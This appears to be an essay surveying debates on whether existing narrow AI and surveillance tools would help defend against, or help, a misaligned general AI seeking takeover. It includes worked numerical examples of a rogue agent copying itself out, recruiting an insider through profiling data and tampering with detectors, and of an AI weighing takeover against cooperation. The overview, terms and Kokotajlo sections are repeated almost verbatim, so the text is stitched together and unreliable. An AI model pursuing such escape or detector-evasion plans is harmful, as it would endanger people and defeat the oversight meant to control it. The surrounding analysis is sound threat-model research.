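# How existing narrow AI and surveillance tools would affect the prospects of a general AI

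## Why the world a general AI arrives in matters

Computers already recognise faces in crowds, flag suspicious bank transfers, search software for flaws and choose which advertisement each person sees. Each of these tools does one kind of job, but AI companies are also working on systems that can do nearly every kind of intellectual job. Since the early days of computing, some researchers have worried that people could lose control of such a system. If that happens, the world will already be full of specialised tools. Some of these tools could help people notice a dangerous AI or keep it out. The AI, or people working with it, could use others to pursue the AI's goals. The tools will also have shifted power among people by then, which affects who decides what the AI may do.

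### Terms

Narrow AI is AI that its makers have built for, or restricted to, one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising faces. A broad language model counts as narrow AI if a company lets it do nothing but look for security flaws. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* traces the term to Ben Goertzel, who introduced it around 2007 as a contrast to narrow AI.

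Whether AGI already exists depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in the journal Nature that it does, according to Erika Johnson of the university, because current language models show the breadth and depth that we accept as general intelligence in an individual human. Todd finds today's systems impressively general but short of AGI. What follows depends little on who is right. The difference between general AI and superintelligence, a system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, matters much more. Eddy Keming Chen, one of the four scholars, complains that people in the debate often conflate the two. This is especially unhelpful when discussing defence, because a safeguard that would stop an AI of roughly human ability may do nothing against a superintelligence.

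An agent is a system that pursues goals over many steps by taking actions, such as running programs, sending messages or spending money, rather than only answering questions. An AI is misaligned if its aims conflict with what its developers or users intend. An aim here is an outcome towards which the system's behaviour steers, whether or not the system has feelings or is conscious. A rogue AI operates outside human control in ways that its developers and users did not intend. A takeover is the extreme case, in which one AI or several together gain lasting power over humanity against its will. Many misaligned systems would never go rogue, and a rogue AI might not come close to a takeover. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It might last weeks or decades, and a long takeoff leaves more time for the rest of the world to change.

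### A world unlike the present

In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) observed that people reasoning about advanced AGI picture it by default "in a world that is basically like the present", although almost everyone agrees that the world will be importantly different by then. He tried to correct this habit by listing things that might plausibly happen before AGI and would matter for AI safety or policy if they did. Three groups of entries concern tools for influencing people, predicting events and acting together.

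He judged the persuasion technology of 2020 crude and weak compared with what one can imagine. Better tools might draw on masses of data about how people respond to different stimuli, coach a user on how to win over a particular target, or write to the target directly. A group with such tools could quickly recruit spies inside a rival group. Governments could use them to control their populations, and companies to control their employees. He also feared damage to what he calls collective epistemology, a society's ability to spot new problems, discuss them and arrive at the truth. In a follow-up, *Persuasion Tools* (2020), he predicted slow progress, with defences improving too, and "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one".

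Forecasting tools might become much better at predicting technological progress, elections or military clashes. Accurate beliefs could prevent unnecessary conflicts, but if only some governments or companies had the tools, the advantage might tempt them into conflicts they would otherwise have avoided. Good forecasts of when AGI will arrive would help safety researchers and policymakers prepare, but could also bring AGI sooner by showing investors that it was within reach.

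Other tools help groups coordinate, such as improved voting systems, AI arbitration and reliable lie detectors. Kokotajlo thought that if only a few groups used them, those groups might gain outsized influence, whereas wide use could reduce conflict and improve judgment overall. A related entry covers technology for making credible promises and threats. He lists companies, terrorist cells, ordinary crowds and rogue AGIs among those who might benefit.

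Kokotajlo calls the exercise a "fun speculative brainstorm" and spent a few seconds on each probability, so none of this is a forecast. I think the list is valuable mainly because it shows how few of its entries are plainly good or bad news.

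## Why the world a general AI arrives in matters

Computers already recognise faces in crowds, flag suspicious bank transfers, search software for flaws and choose which advertisement each person sees. Each of these tools does one kind of job. AI companies are also working on systems that can do nearly every kind of intellectual job, and some researchers have worried since the early days of computing that people could lose control of such a system. If that happens, specialised tools will already be widespread. Some could help people notice a dangerous AI or keep it out of computer systems, but the AI, or people working with it, could use others for its own ends. The tools will also have shifted power among people by then, which affects who decides what the AI may do.

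### Terms

Narrow AI is AI built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising faces. A broad language model also counts as narrow if a company restricts it to one kind of task, such as finding security flaws. General AI, usually called AGI (short for "artificial general intelligence"), can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, traces the term to Ben Goertzel, who introduced it around 2007 as a contrast to narrow AI.

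Whether AGI already exists depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego reports that four scholars there argued in Nature that it does, because current language models show the breadth and depth that people accept as general intelligence in an individual human. Todd finds today's systems impressively general but short of AGI. What follows depends little on who is right. It depends much more on the difference between general AI and superintelligence, a system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Eddy Keming Chen, one of the four scholars, complains that the debate often confuses the two. This confusion is especially unhelpful in discussions of defence, because a safeguard that would stop an AI of roughly human ability may do nothing against a superintelligence.

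An agent is a system that pursues goals over many steps by acting (running programs, sending messages, spending money) as well as answering questions. An AI is misaligned if its aims conflict with what its developers or users intend. An "aim" here is an outcome that the system's behaviour steers towards, and the term implies nothing about feelings or consciousness. A rogue AI operates outside human control in ways that its developers and users did not intend. A takeover is the extreme case, in which one or more AIs gain lasting power over humanity against its will. Many misaligned systems would never go rogue, and a rogue AI might not come close to a takeover. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff gives the rest of the world more time to change.

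### A world unlike the present

In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) observed that people reasoning about advanced AGI by default picture it "in a world that is basically like the present", although almost everyone agrees that the world will be importantly different by then. To correct this habit, Kokotajlo listed things that might plausibly happen first and would matter for AI safety or policy if they did. Several concern tools for influencing people, predicting events and acting together.

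He judged the persuasion technology of 2020 crude and weak compared with what one can imagine. Better tools might draw on masses of data about how people respond to different stimuli, coach a user on how to win over a particular target, or write to the target directly. A group that had them could quickly recruit spies inside a rival group. Governments could use them to control their populations, and companies their employees. He also feared damage to what he calls collective epistemology, a society's ability to spot new problems, discuss them and arrive at the truth. But in a follow-up, *Persuasion Tools* (2020), he predicted gradual progress, with defences improving too, and "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one".

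Forecasting tools might become much better at predicting technological progress, elections or military clashes. Accurate beliefs could prevent unnecessary conflicts, but if only some governments or companies had the tools, their advantage might encourage conflict. Good forecasts of when AGI will arrive would help safety researchers and policymakers prepare, but investors would also learn from them that AGI was within reach, which could bring it sooner.

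Other tools, such as improved voting systems, AI arbitration and lie detectors, help groups coordinate. Kokotajlo thought that if only a few groups used them, those groups might gain outsized influence, but that wide use could generally reduce conflict and improve judgment. A related entry covers technology that lets someone make a promise or threat that others can rely on. He lists companies, terrorist cells, ordinary crowds and rogue AGIs among those who might benefit.

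Kokotajlo calls the exercise a "fun speculative brainstorm" and spent a few seconds on each probability, so none of this is a forecast. Very few of the entries are plainly good or bad news, because the same tool can stabilize or destabilize the world depending on who has it and how many others do.

### How capable an AI must be to be dangerous

If the surroundings vary this much, so does the level of ability at which an AI becomes a threat. The standard argument, that an AGI could become superintelligent and a superintelligence could take over the world, doesn't account for this. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) considers an AI that has only the abilities needed for a takeover. Such a system might be mediocre at most things and still be dangerous. Sotala calls these abilities crucial capabilities and concentrates on three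 that could do major damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

Sotala argues that the level of a crucial capability an AI needs to pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself. In biological warfare, for example, an AI that can design a fairly contagious pathogen is a grave threat if the world takes weeks to notice an outbreak, but a smaller one if it takes hours. The threshold can also be very low. Whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence, so an AI that gained influence over that person would not need exceptional skill at weapons design.

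The idea resembles an older one, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers", which are the skills that would matter most to an AI seeking control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter where Bostrom sets them out, includes strategizing and social manipulation among them. It also points out that an AI strong only at AI research might use that skill to build its own social skills, which complicates any plan to keep an AI below every threshold at once. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, goes further than Sotala in one respect, arguing that the danger would remain even if AIs had roughly the same abilities as humans.

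"Dangerous" can refer to different levels of threat. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". Sotala adds a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. An AI could reach the lower threshold without coming near the higher one, for instance by launching a plan too early and killing hundreds of millions of people before anyone contained it.

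An AI might act before it is fully prepared because it fears that a rival will act first. Sotala imagines two AGIs, each of which could dominate the world if it prepared for long enough. The longer either one waits, the more likely the other is to act first, so each has reason to act when its chances are as good as they will get, even if they are slim. Better defences lower an AI's chance of success, but they do not guarantee that it never tries, and a failed attempt could still be a catastrophe.

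### What existing tools could do

Existing tools affect a general AI's prospects in three ways. Some resist the AI. Fraud monitors and network sensors can reveal unusual activity. Other measures harden targets in advance, making systems, institutions or people more difficult to attack. For example, a programmer fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it, or a bank requires two people to approve every large payment.

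The AI could also use existing tools. Suppose a rogue agent needs an accomplice inside a power company. It has to find out who works there, who has the right access, and who is in debt or holds a grudge. Inferring such things from personal data is called profiling, and tailoring a message to the profile is called personalised persuasion. If advertisers, data brokers and police forces have already assembled the profiles, the agent needs only access to them, which a human ally might be able to provide legally.

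Tools also change who holds power. Kokotajlo notes that better surveillance could let governments police technological development selectively, and would make terrorism harder and totalitarianism easier. A government with that power could shut down a reckless AI project, but it might also leave very few people able to object if its own project went wrong.

In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google starts following the advice of a strategy AI and becomes too powerful for society to stop. Hard-to-understand code from the AI then detects and quietly sabotages other developers' AI projects. The AI never escapes its confinement, but Sotala describes such a system as effectively in control. Although it officially only gives advice, the advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

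One tool can have all three effects. For example, a hospital can use an AI that finds software flaws to find and repair those in its own systems. A rogue AI that obtains a copy can use it to break into the same systems. A government that has the tool a year before its rivals can read their secrets for that year, even if no rogue AI ever appears. Whether a technology is defensive therefore depends largely on who runs it, which systems they run it on, and who could take it over.

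### An invented example

A hypothetical plan with invented numbers can illustrate how much these effects could matter. Suppose a misaligned agent inside a company must copy itself to an outside server, get money, break into a supplier's network, recruit a human helper there and seize control of an important system. People have a chance *d* of detecting each step, and detection ends the plan. If the steps are independent, so that getting away with one doesn't change the chance of detection at the next, a plan with *n* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

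| Situation | Steps | Detection per step | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor detectors | 5 | 5% | 77% |
| Good detectors | 5 | 40% | 8% |
| Good detectors, but profiling tools shorten the plan | 3 | 40% | 22% |
| The AI weakens the good detectors | 5 | 10% | 59% |
| The AI does both | 3 | 10% | 73% |

The second row shows why some people put their hopes in detection. A sensor that misses more than half of what it should catch still stops the plan more than nine times in ten, because the agent has to get past it five times. Even a 13% chance of detection per step would bring the plan's chance of success just below 50%.

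The remaining rows show why others are unimpressed. In the third, the agent uses a profiling database to find an employee of the supplier who already runs the important system and badly needs money. Persuading that person replaces breaking in, finding a helper and seizing control, so the chance of success nearly triples even though the detectors are as good as before. In the fourth, the agent keeps the original plan but tampers with the detectors. If it both recruits the employee and tampers with the detectors, the defenders are almost back where they started. Hardening, by contrast, would lower the original plan's chance of success from 8% to about 3% if it added two steps.

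These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If all five steps pass through the same blind spot, the agent in effect faces one test, and a 40% detector leaves it a 60% chance of success. Suspicion can build up, however, which would make the later steps riskier than the table implies. The example also assumes that people act on what they detect. If they ignored half the alarms at random, a 40% detector would work like a 20% one, and the five-step plan would succeed about a third of the time.

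There is also no reason to expect only one attempt. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) addresses the criticism that stories of AI catastrophe need a series of events to go the AI's way, including that nobody notices in time. Sotala replies that there are many possible routes, any one of which could be enough, so blocking a single route achieves little. If ten separate AIs each tried a plan with the example's 8% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 55%.

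### Four views

Nobody knows the real values, and people who have thought about the matter disagree even about which way existing tools would push them.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin argues that a well-equipped world could resist an AI takeover, and that the AI 2027 scenario ends in disaster only because it assumes the leading AI improves rapidly while everyone else's defences do not. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that less capable tools would not stop a superintelligence, since by then the most capable AIs might be the only ones developing the defences and could sabotage any that threatened their plans. A third view is that today's surveillance, profiling and persuasion systems would make a takeover easier, because an AI or its allies could seize them. A fourth is that governments should use narrow AI, including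 mass surveillance if necessary, to stop anyone from building a dangerous general AI.

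## The view that a well-equipped world could withstand a general AI

The case for optimism starts with ordinary computer security. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argued in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017) that a world safe against AGI would already be safe against cyberattack, because an AGI could do everything today's hackers do and more. Protection from a general AI therefore requires fixing computer security, and that work is useful even if no dangerous AI ever appears.

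On this argument, secure computers are necessary, but they may not be sufficient. An AI might still win by some other means, or break through security that is good enough to stop people. Peterson and colleagues answer the second worry by pointing out that a formal proof of security holds however intelligent the attacker is. Even a superintelligence cannot exploit a mistake that does not exist, just as it cannot find a largest prime number. Their main example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what all other programs can access). Its developers proved mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that the code does what its specification requires.

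Most of the necessary techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can use a file or device only if it holds an unforgeable token for that file or device. An infected game on an ordinary desktop computer can often read whatever its user can read, but with capabilities it could read only its own saved games.

Other writers have carried the argument beyond computers. Put together, the premises are roughly these:

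1. What an AI can achieve depends on its lead over everyone else, including their tools.
2. Very capable tools can exist before a hostile general AI does, in the hands of people it does not control.
3. Some defences work no matter how intelligent the attacker is.
4. Defenders can cover the main routes to a takeover well enough that an attempt would probably fail, at least in part.
5. People will install the defences in time.

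### People with tools

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that takeover stories often confuse supercapabilities with superpowers by setting a superintelligence against people as they are today. A supercapability is an ability that is enormous by present standards. A superpower, in Bostrom's sense, has to exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so only one agent at a time can have a given superpower. Superintelligence guarantees supercapabilities, but whether it brings superpowers depends on what everyone else can already do. An AI that finds software flaws a thousand times faster than any person would have a superpower among unaided programmers, but not if every software company had already used an equally good flaw-finder for years.

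In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a similar point about planning in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They separate short-term AI, which produces things people can judge on their merits (a bridge design, a piece of software), from long-term AI, which pursues strategies over years. They then imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run and staffed entirely by AI. People would lose control only if the all-AI firm had a large advantage, which Barak and Edelman doubt. Better models and faster computers greatly improve tomorrow's weather forecast, but no forecast for a particular day next year beats the historical average by much. If politics and business are similarly chaotic, extra intelligence helps least with the long-range plans that a takeover might need.

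Some of Barak and Edelman's evidence is thin. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which future chief executives of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors about 1.2, and infer that raw information-processing ability matters less for long-term leadership. But the scores cover only the human range, and boards also choose executives for reasons other than planning ability. Chess is also an awkward precedent because, as they concede in a footnote, teams of a human and a chess engine used to beat engines alone, until the engines became so strong that the human was presumably superfluous.

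Barak and Edelman also thought that long-term AI would be hard to train. If each step of a task has some chance *p* of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward after *H* steps is (1 − *p*)ᴴ. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each of 100 steps, the system reaches a reward only about 0.6% of the time, so it rarely gets feedback to learn from. This obstacle looks smaller now than it did in 2022. By July 2025, according to Vitalik Buterin, the length of the tasks that AIs could complete alone was doubling roughly every seven months. This doesn't show that an AI can run a ten-year strategy, but a takeover may not need one. Breaking into a network is a short-term task, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking.

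In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace similarly argues from history that an AI somewhat smarter than a person should not be expected to outdo a whole society. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from shared knowledge and coordination. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help. Grace also notes that people become more capable as their tools improve. An AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who had image generators.

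Grace offers these points as gaps in the standard argument for AI risk, but she also lists advantages that an agent would keep. It can consider its final goal at every stage of its work, and it has no clumsy interface with its tools. She expects the interface to matter little in large, one-off decisions but more in strategic situations that change quickly. A cyberattack is such a situation. She also guesses that AIs will absorb information and coordinate better than people do, which would let many AIs match a society that one AI could not. People with tools might therefore keep up with AIs in science and planning but be too slow in a fight, unless they had already prepared their defences.

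### Tools before agents

Drexler expects such preparation to be possible because AI develops through services that companies build for bounded tasks, such as translation. AI research also consists of bounded tasks, and automating them speeds up progress without requiring any single system with wide-ranging goals. Eventually the collection of services could do nearly everything, including building new services on request. Even a service far better than any human at its task, such as translation, need not pursue goals beyond that task. By the time somebody built a superintelligent agent with bad aims, Drexler argues, the world could already have defensive services of comparable ability.

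Preparation would begin with a simulated design contest in which AI "red teams" invent attacks and AI "blue teams" invent ways to stop them. The attackers would be granted hypothetical technologies, but the defenders would have far more resources. Defenders would then deploy the winning designs before anyone needed them. After that, they would monitor physical capabilities to establish a reliable upper limit on what any untrustworthy actor could do, and use enough force to block threats. The defenders would need to know only what an AI could physically do, so they would not have to know its goals or give it good values.

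Drexler calls this an abstract sketch and leaves open how governments with conflicting interests would agree to it. He also accepts that the same services could help people build dangerous agents. Events since 2019 have only partly matched his expectations. Companies sell AI as a service, but the services now include general-purpose agents, which he thought offered no compelling value.

Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, also focuses on everyone else's progress in his objection to *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario's worse ending, American and Chinese companies race each other, and a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world and then kills everyone. The same ending has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and nanobots emerging by 2030. Buterin finds it inconsistent that everyone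 else's defences do not improve in such a world. He reasons that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

His complaint is fair if the second-strongest AI works for somebody else, which Kokotajlo doubts.

### Three routes to a takeover

In *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. It waits until they have infected almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors.

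Buterin thinks that technologies already under development would spoil this plan. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps clean the air. Automatic tests could tell people within hours that they are infected, and continuous genetic sequencing could pick up new viruses, so the weapons would not spread unnoticed. He estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, quick quarantine by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

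Epidemiologists measure contagiousness by R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if the number falls below 1. For measles, among the most contagious diseases known, R₀ is often put at 12 to 18, so dividing transmission by 18 would just about stop it. But if better air only halved transmission, the total factor would drop to 9 and measles would spread. The figures also depend on nearly everyone having the equipment, and an engineered disease could be more contagious than measles. Buterin disputes that the AI could count on a clean victory, but he accepts that a biological war with it would remain extremely dangerous, and that these measures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules).

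Buterin is more hopeful about hacking, although many security professionals believe that defenders can only patch flaws as they turn up. At first, an attacker with the only superhuman flaw-finder could do a lot of damage. Once such tools are generally available, developers can run them on every program before releasing it, which leaves attackers much less to find. As support, he cites an AI-generated survey in which the number of flaws per thousand lines of code falls over time. He expects flaws to persist where people struggle to specify what they want and in programs where security matters little, but not in the software that keeps people alive.

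He also answers doubters by pointing out that *AI 2027* assumes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If all of them together cannot write code without such flaws, he argues, then superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario supposes. This is a good argument about what is technically possible, but it helps the defenders only if some AI that capable writes their code honestly.

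An AI could also try to convince people that they need no defences. Buterin proposes two remedies, a more fragmented internet and personal AI that runs on a user's own device and acts in that user's interest. An early example of the second is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that checks links and rumours on the phone itself. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI almost as capable. Equipping everybody in time would be very hard, but in a scenario this fast it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key programmers. He observes that many of them already consult several AIs before making decisions.

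Buterin is counting partly on deterrence, so the defences do not need to be perfect. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose from an attack that only partly succeeds. Deterrence could fail in Sotala's case of two rival AIs, where an AI that expects its rival to strike first may attack even when its chances are poor.

The countermeasures also depend on three conditions. First, local authorities must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control them all. Second, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. Third, it must not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defence. Buterin thinks the first condition could go either way, depending on whether governments hand policing to a single contractor or choose local and open-source systems. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding,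 all three would hold only about half the time. They are unlikely to be independent, since an AI that hacked the police and the news media would violate all three.

### Limits that apply to any intelligence

The proof of seL4 covers one piece of software. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater of the policy institute RAND look for defences that would hold more widely, based on the limits that computation, information theory and physics place on even a superintelligence. They present the feasibility of such defences as a hypothesis to test.

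This view takes its method from security engineering. Its basic building blocks, called primitives, rest on mathematics or physics. Protocols define how primitives interact, and practices keep the protocols usable in the real world. A threat model specifies what the attacker can do, so engineers can assess whether a system is secure against that attacker instead of treating intelligence as unlimited power.

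In their example, Alice wants to send Bob a message, and an AI called AIvan wants to read it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater assume an ever more capable AIvan, and Alice and Bob add safeguards in response:

- **Keys.** AIvan can discover encryption keys stored on a computer, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline.
- **Signals.** Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, which an eavesdropper could use to recover what it is processing. They put the equipment inside Faraday shielding, a conductive enclosure that blocks the signals.
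- **Ciphers.** A powerful quantum computer could break some of today's most widely used encryption. They switch to post-quantum algorithms, for which nobody knows an efficient attack.
- **New science.** AIvan might invent new physics, so they finally rely on a one-time pad.

A one-time pad is a truly random key as long as the message. Alice combines each letter of the message with the corresponding letter of the key, and Bob, who has the same key, reverses the process. AIvan can try every possible key, but this produces every possible message of that length. One key turns the intercepted text into STAY and another turns it into FLEE, and nothing in the text favours either. Because seeing the coded text *c* doesn't change the probability of any message *m* (P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*)), more computing power doesn't help AIvan.

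Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind post-quantum ciphers are hard, so a better mathematician, human or artificial, might find a quick way to solve them. The one-time pad doesn't have this weakness, but it is very inconvenient. The sender and receiver must exchange the key safely in advance, keep it secret and never use any part of it twice. That is practical for a few vital links, such as orders to a military base, but hardly for the whole internet.

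AIvan could also ignore the mathematics and talk Bob into revealing the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", meaning routes around a security protocol. They argue that persuasion is never certain and that every attempt risks exposure. Defenders can also require several people to approve an action, or divide a secret among them. Suppose AIvan has a 10% chance of persuading any one person. If it needs three particular people and the chances are independent, its chance of success is 0.1%. In practice, organisations include extra people in case someone falls ill. If any three of five people are enough, AIvan's chance rises to almost 0.9%. If the same forged order from their boss would fool either all of them or none, the chances are no longer independent and AIvan's chance is 10% again.

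Nobody knows the true figure for a superintelligence. Peterson and colleagues found it implausible that people would be gullible enough to release a confined AI just because it asked persuasively. But in informal experiments in the early 2000s, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked some of his human gatekeepers into letting him out.

Critics reply that human attackers have already defeated several of these safeguards, so a superintelligence presumably could too. The Stuxnet worm reached an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on removable drives, even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. A Faraday cage does not stop an employee from carrying data out, and encryption does not help once the person with the key gives it away.

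These failures happened in what Vermeer and Heitzenrater call practices, the part of the system that depends on people. None of them broke a law of physics or mathematics. The two researchers hope to make attacks slow, expensive and easier to detect, which would give people time to respond, but they do not promise perfect protection. Stuxnet is a mixed precedent because people did discover it, but only after it had damaged centrifuges.

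A more serious difficulty is that Alice and Bob have an unusually easy job, because they only need to keep one message secret. A power grid has to keep running while taking instructions from thousands of people and machines. Food, water and weapons also need protection, and an AI could attack with an invention that no one had included in the threat model. The RAND argument is therefore most convincing for a small number of critical systems.

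### What the conclusion depends on

The case could hold even if several of these arguments failed. AI might turn out to be much better than people at long-term strategy, contrary to Barak and Edelman, but a flawless kernel would still have no flaws for it to exploit. If ultraviolet lamps disappoint, another way of cleaning the air may work. But the case depends on the claims that somebody other than the hostile AI has tools of nearly the same quality, and that people install what those tools produce before they need it.

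Some of the strongest doubts about whether security measures would be installed come from optimists. Peterson and colleagues write that a security measure is unlikely to spread widely if it makes software even 3% more costly to run. A proof about software also assumes that the chip running it works as specified, but a manufacturer could have hidden a trapdoor in it. They describe an open-source processor that people could check for tampering, but they consider it commercially hopeless because it would run at least ten times slower. They predict that after a major breach, organisations will put even more effort into familiar methods that do not work, because nobody gets blamed for following best practice.

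They hope that secure systems can grow alongside insecure ones and gradually displace them, as personal computers displaced mainframes. They saw a start in cryptocurrency, where thieves attack constantly and victims have no bank to refund them, so insecure systems fail early. But a secure base did not protect the programs people built on it. The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, contained a known bug, and attackers took about $60 million worth of currency from it even though Ethereum itself worked as designed.

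Peterson and colleagues, Drexler and Buterin also distrust plans in which one well-behaved AI protects everybody, because nothing would be left to restrain it if it went wrong. Peterson and colleagues take the US Constitution as a model, since its framers tried to avoid tyranny by setting institutions against one another rather than by finding a perfect ruler. For similar reasons, Buterin warns American companies against racing to beat China and worries about opposition to open-source AI, although he still favours slowing down superintelligence. On rivalry between states, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly advises the United States to build resilience and ways of countering AI-enabled attacks, whoever gets to AGI first.

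Spreading power in this way takes time, and Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that a fast takeoff is more likely than a slow one. They answer that developers with enough control over the first AGI to give it the right goals also have enough to stop it from seizing power, and can distribute the technology to many parties instead. If the developers lack that control, neither plan is possible, and only defences already in place can help.

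## The view that lesser tools cannot hold a superintelligence

Drexler, Buterin and the other optimists want strong defences in place before a hostile superintelligence appears, but many writers on AI risk doubt that those defences would hold. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote of an AI that people try to confine: "sooner or later, it will out". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the line in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025) to sum up a traditional scepticism about boxing in an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

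People often conflate four arguments for this view. A superintelligence might find a route that no defender foresaw. It might have made the defenders' best tools itself, and made them badly. One or two AI projects might have absorbed all the others before anyone tests the defences. And if several misaligned AIs exist, they might cooperate. Each argument is a reason to expect the defences to fail together, which is much worse than failing one at a time.

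### Routes that nobody foresaw

Buterin replied to the particular attacks in *AI 2027*. In a comment on Kokotajlo's response, the AI researcher Abram Demski objected that a superintelligence would probably have a better plan than any people can think of. If so, showing that one plan would fail is weak evidence that every plan would.

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts their story of a disaster. In it, an AI releases a virus that spreads easily and seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, and people then turn to the same AI for cures. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that the two writers offer this only as an example, because nobody can know how a disaster would really happen.

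Carlsmith distinguishes plans that people could not have thought of from plans that they could not recognise even as the AI carried them out. A burglar who tunnels into a museum from the shop next door may surprise the guards but still set off the alarm. If every step of the burglary looks like routine maintenance, the alarm may never go off. Even a defender as clever as the attacker may fail. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting and the other hired to protect it. The second could think of any particular theft, but there are far too many possible thefts to block them all in advance.

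Some people look to history for a precedent. In the 2014 discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage in Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, one reader pointed out that Cortés and Pizarro each conquered a large empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that European diseases and many local allies also helped the Spanish. Kokotajlo later replied that an AGI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AGI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end.

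The diseases are harder to dismiss, since the Spanish spread them by accident. The Aztecs and Incas also had no warning. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with the world of 2014, which was completely unprepared, but he would be "quite surprised" if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

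Anyone can object to any defence that an AI might find an unforeseen way past it, so the objection cannot settle the matter alone. Such a way also has to exist before an AI can find it, as Peterson and colleagues pointed out about software flaws. The objection supports only a probability, which could be large or small, that the defenders have missed something.

### When every detector fails at once

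Even a modest probability makes a large difference. In the invented five-step plan, detectors with a 40% chance of catching each step held the AI to an 8% chance of success. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the AI knows a route that none of the detectors can see. If it does, it succeeds. If it doesn't, it has to take its chances with the detectors as before. Writing *q* for the chance of an unforeseen route, *d* for detection per step and *n* for the number of steps, its overall chance of success is

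*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.08 ≈ 0.35

| Chance of an unforeseen route | Detection per step | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 8% |
| 30% | 40% | 35% |
| 30% | 80% | 30% |
| 10% | 40% | 17% |

Doubling the quality of the detectors barely helps, because they were already stopping most of the attempts they could see. A gap shared by all five detectors removes the advantage of having five, as the shared blind spot did in the original example. This is why correlated failure is so important to the pessimists' case: they can accept everything the optimists say about how well each tool works and still expect the whole set to fail.

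The 30% is made up, like the other numbers. If it were 5%, the overall chance would be about 12%. The mathematical and physical safeguards that Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose are meant to lower the 30%, at least for a few critical systems.

Correlated failure also weakens deterrence, on which Buterin partly relies. In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith describes how an AI might decide whether to go rogue. It weighs how much it wants power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be if it behaved. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 20 and a failed attempt at 0. If an attempt has an 8% chance of success, its expected value is only 8, so the AI cooperates. But an AI that has found a route past every detector knows that it has, so it values an attempt at nearly 100. The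 35% is only the estimate of an outsider, who lacks that knowledge. Deterrence would prevent the reckless attempts but leave the 30% risk from attempts that are almost sure to work. It might also encourage an AI without such a route to behave well while it looked for one.

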